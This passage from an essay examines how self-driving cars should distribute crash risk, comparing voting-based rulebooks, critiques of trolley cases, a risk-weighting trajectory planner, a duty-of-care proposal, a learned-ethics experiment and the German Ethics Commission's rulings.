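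Of three groups, two prefer least total harm to protecting the worst-off, two prefer protecting the worst-off to never endangering the uninvolved, and two prefer never endangering the uninvolved to least total harm. These majority preferences form a circle, so the winner depends on the order in which the options are put to a vote. A rulebook needs a ranking of trajectories without such circles, which majority votes among the public that is supposed to write it can fail to produce.

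Philosophers also disagree about whether voting is the right approach. As Keeling reports, Johannes Himmelreich argues that people will never agree on moral principles, so society needs a compromise that most can accept. Keeling replies that acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, because an immoral rule would still be wrong even if the public chose it. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles who may overrule the public or on what grounds.

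Engineers are not obvious candidates to set the rule. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls warning in 2012 that there is not always one right design choice and that engineers should not presume to know it. Letting each owner choose the settings would be worse, because owners would probably protect themselves, as Bonnefon's respondents did, and the risk would fall on people who had no say. A parliament has the best claim, since it also answers to pedestrians and can revise the rule later.

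### Do trolley cases mislead?

Many engineers think the debate started from the wrong examples. In a trolley case, as Keeling defines it, the car must choose between two actions whose outcomes are certain, and neither can satisfy everyone affected. Real cars have many options, all with uncertain outcomes. Stephen Zoepf, who directed Stanford's automotive research centre, called agonising over the problem "not productive" in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*. Zoepf thinks the more important question is how much risk society will accept.

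Himmelreich adds the practical objection that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while a faster car has too little control left to choose. The van example suggests that some speeds fall between these two cases. At 60 km/h the car stops in time, but at 80 km/h it cannot stop but still has time to swerve.

The choice is still a moral one when the outcomes are small risks instead of certain deaths. Suppose a car passing a cyclist can move 20 cm closer to the centre line, which lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist by 3 in 10 million and raises the chance of hitting an oncoming vehicle by 1 in 10 million. Passengers would not notice the difference, but over 100 million such passes the fleet would have 30 fewer collisions with cyclists and 10 more with vehicles. The developer would have decided who bears the risk. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher,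 argued in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020, first published in 2014) that accepting and apportioning risk are ethical decisions, and that human drivers will not be there to oversee them.

Official tests rarely cover everyday ethical conflicts. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* notes that the UN's reference models of a careful driver deal with critical events, such as another car cutting in, and not with the full range of these conflicts.

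Keeling's defence of trolley cases uses the standard formula for decisions under uncertainty:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Prediction software can estimate the probabilities, but people still have to choose the values the car acts on. Simplified cases help to test those values. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and the car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. If total harm were all that mattered, the car would have to do so, and most people recoil from that conclusion.

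Keeling accepts that trolley cases make bad programming instructions, because they assume knowledge that no car has and explicit crash rules that a learned model doesn't contain. The critics are right on this point, but the cases are still useful for testing principles.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a risk-based planner. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates, for every road user, the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. Risk is probability times harm, and each road user's risk from a trajectory is the highest value along it.

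Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 34 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 32 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A formula fitted to US crash data converts these speed changes into harm values between 0 and 1. It has separate versions for protected and unprotected people but does not account for age or sex.

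The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and considers only those in the best level available. If none is fully valid, it picks the one with the lowest risk cost:

J = w(B) × J(B) + w(E) × J(E) + w(M) × J(M) − w(B) × J(R)

- J(B) is the average risk over all road users.
- J(E) is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
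- J(M) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. An exponent can reduce its influence.
- J(R) is a discount for risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The table shows the formula's results for the van example, using the invented injury figures above and assuming a 10% risk of a head-on collision, one person in each car, no discount for responsibility, and that both movements exceed the acceptable risk.

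| Term | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Inequality of risk | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Total with the weight for greatest harm cut to 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With equal weights the car brakes, but with the lower weight for the greatest harm it swerves. The discount can switch the result back to braking. If the pedestrian's responsibility is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the discount is averaged over the three people as the risk is, the last total for braking falls to 0.28.

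Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This suggests that a car can often protect others with little added risk to its passengers.

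The crash results were less conclusive, because the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to people outside the car. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They also left out the responsibility discount, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) extends the planner with a better network for predicting movements, but better predictions do not determine the weights. The formula from Geisslinger and colleagues is useful because it makes the disagreement precise, but they used equal weights as an example and left the real values to a future social consensus.

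### Grounding the answer in the duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford think that the law already contains the answer. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out their proposal. The car's first obligation is its duty of care to every road user, then comes avoiding harm, and then the traffic code. The car may break a traffic rule only under four conditions:

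1. A collision is imminent.
2. The car cannot avoid it lawfully.
3. Obeying the rule would do more harm.
4. Breaking the rule does not violate the duty of care to anyone else.

They apply this to a pedestrian who suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another car is coming, the automated car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

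In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that when someone creates a conflict, the car should resolve it with that person, "without bringing other people into it". Nobody can predict the injuries from a crash well enough to trade one against another, and a company that programmed its cars to take one life to save five would probably face heavy liability. Under this approach, people who follow the rules would also know they have nothing to fear from the car.

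This proposal is the most practical, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's injuries and uses concepts courts already apply. At the time of the interview, Ford was using it to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

The duty of care is less decisive than it seems, because engineers have to choose the minimum distance that defines it. The car violates this duty if its manoeuvre brings it within that distance of another road user. In the van example, the two cars are 17 to 39 m apart when the automated car returns to its lane, so a minimum of 15 m would allow the swerve and one of 40 m would forbid it. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that too large a distance could rule out useful evasive manoeuvres.

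They also treat every collision as equally bad. A car would have to hit a pedestrian at 34 km/h rather than scrape a slow-moving vehicle in the next lane. The law is more flexible. Under Florida's jury instructions on necessity, which the paper quotes, jurors consider whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

The paper takes a side in an ethical debate, although it promises a solution with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". It cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who concluded that saving more people does not justify violating one person's rights, a premise that a utilitarian would reject. The proposal is convincing when the risk to the oncoming driver is large, but much less so when a tiny risk to that driver would save the pedestrian from certain impact.

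### Training a car on moral theories

Goodall concluded in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) that there is no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software. An alternative is to have a model learn them from people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this with two moral theories in *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026).

The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which a crash was imminent and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. A small neural network chose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The "utilitarian" answer was whichever option hit the fewest pedestrians, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

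Two students with no training in ethics then compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned to score actions so that the scores predicted these choices:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The network was then trained on a reward that combined this learned score (70%) with fixed safety terms (30%).

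With human feedback, the utilitarian network gave the prescribed answer in 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without it. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network learned ethics as people practise it.

The results do not support such a broad conclusion. Always swerving left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios, yet the trained network never swerved left. That looks at least as much like a training failure as a moral outlook, and the researchers report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings. They also acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general.

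The researchers accept that the Kantian result is no more informative, because a network can learn to give the same answer every time without any moral reasoning. The rule also distorts Kant's principle, which forbids using people merely as a means and does not require a car to stay on course.

The experiment is even further from real driving. The researchers did not run the network in a driving simulator, and they removed braking from its options because they assumed it could not prevent the crash. Braking can still make such a crash much less severe, as in the van example.

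### Numbers, passengers and fault

One unresolved dispute is whether a car should take into account how many people it might injure, a question that divided even the experts on Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The commission ruled that nobody may offset one victim against another, but also that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reconciled the two by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified in advance but lowers the risk for everyone.

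The comparison holds only if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, as the Commission required. A rule that allows more swerving does not meet this requirement, because it helps people who walk a lot and endangers people who drive a lot. The Commission could not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them, and it recommended further study.

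People also disagree about how much priority passengers should get. The Commission held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. It did not say clearly which group includes robotaxi passengers, who choose to travel by car but do not control it. Moral Machine users weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, to a similar extent in all three clusters, while Bonnefon's respondents wanted their own cars to protect them. The German ordinance forbids putting occupants first where lives are at stake, but this leaves open whether they should count equally or for less.

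An empty robotaxi avoids this problem. If it were certain that nobody was in or near the broken-down van, the robotaxi could steer into the van to miss the pedestrian, and anyone who puts life before property should approve.

Fault is the hardest factor to handle while the car is moving. In Gerdes's approach, the car owes full care even to someone who has broken the rules, but will not endanger a third person to save them. Geisslinger and colleagues give the rule-breaker's risk less weight, partly to discourage people from stepping out in the belief that the car will always stop. Yet they concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and that a car cannot be expected to know everything relevant. The pedestrian may also be a child, whom this will not deter. A court can establish such facts afterwards, so developers should give fault little weight in deciding how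 hard the car tries to avoid someone.
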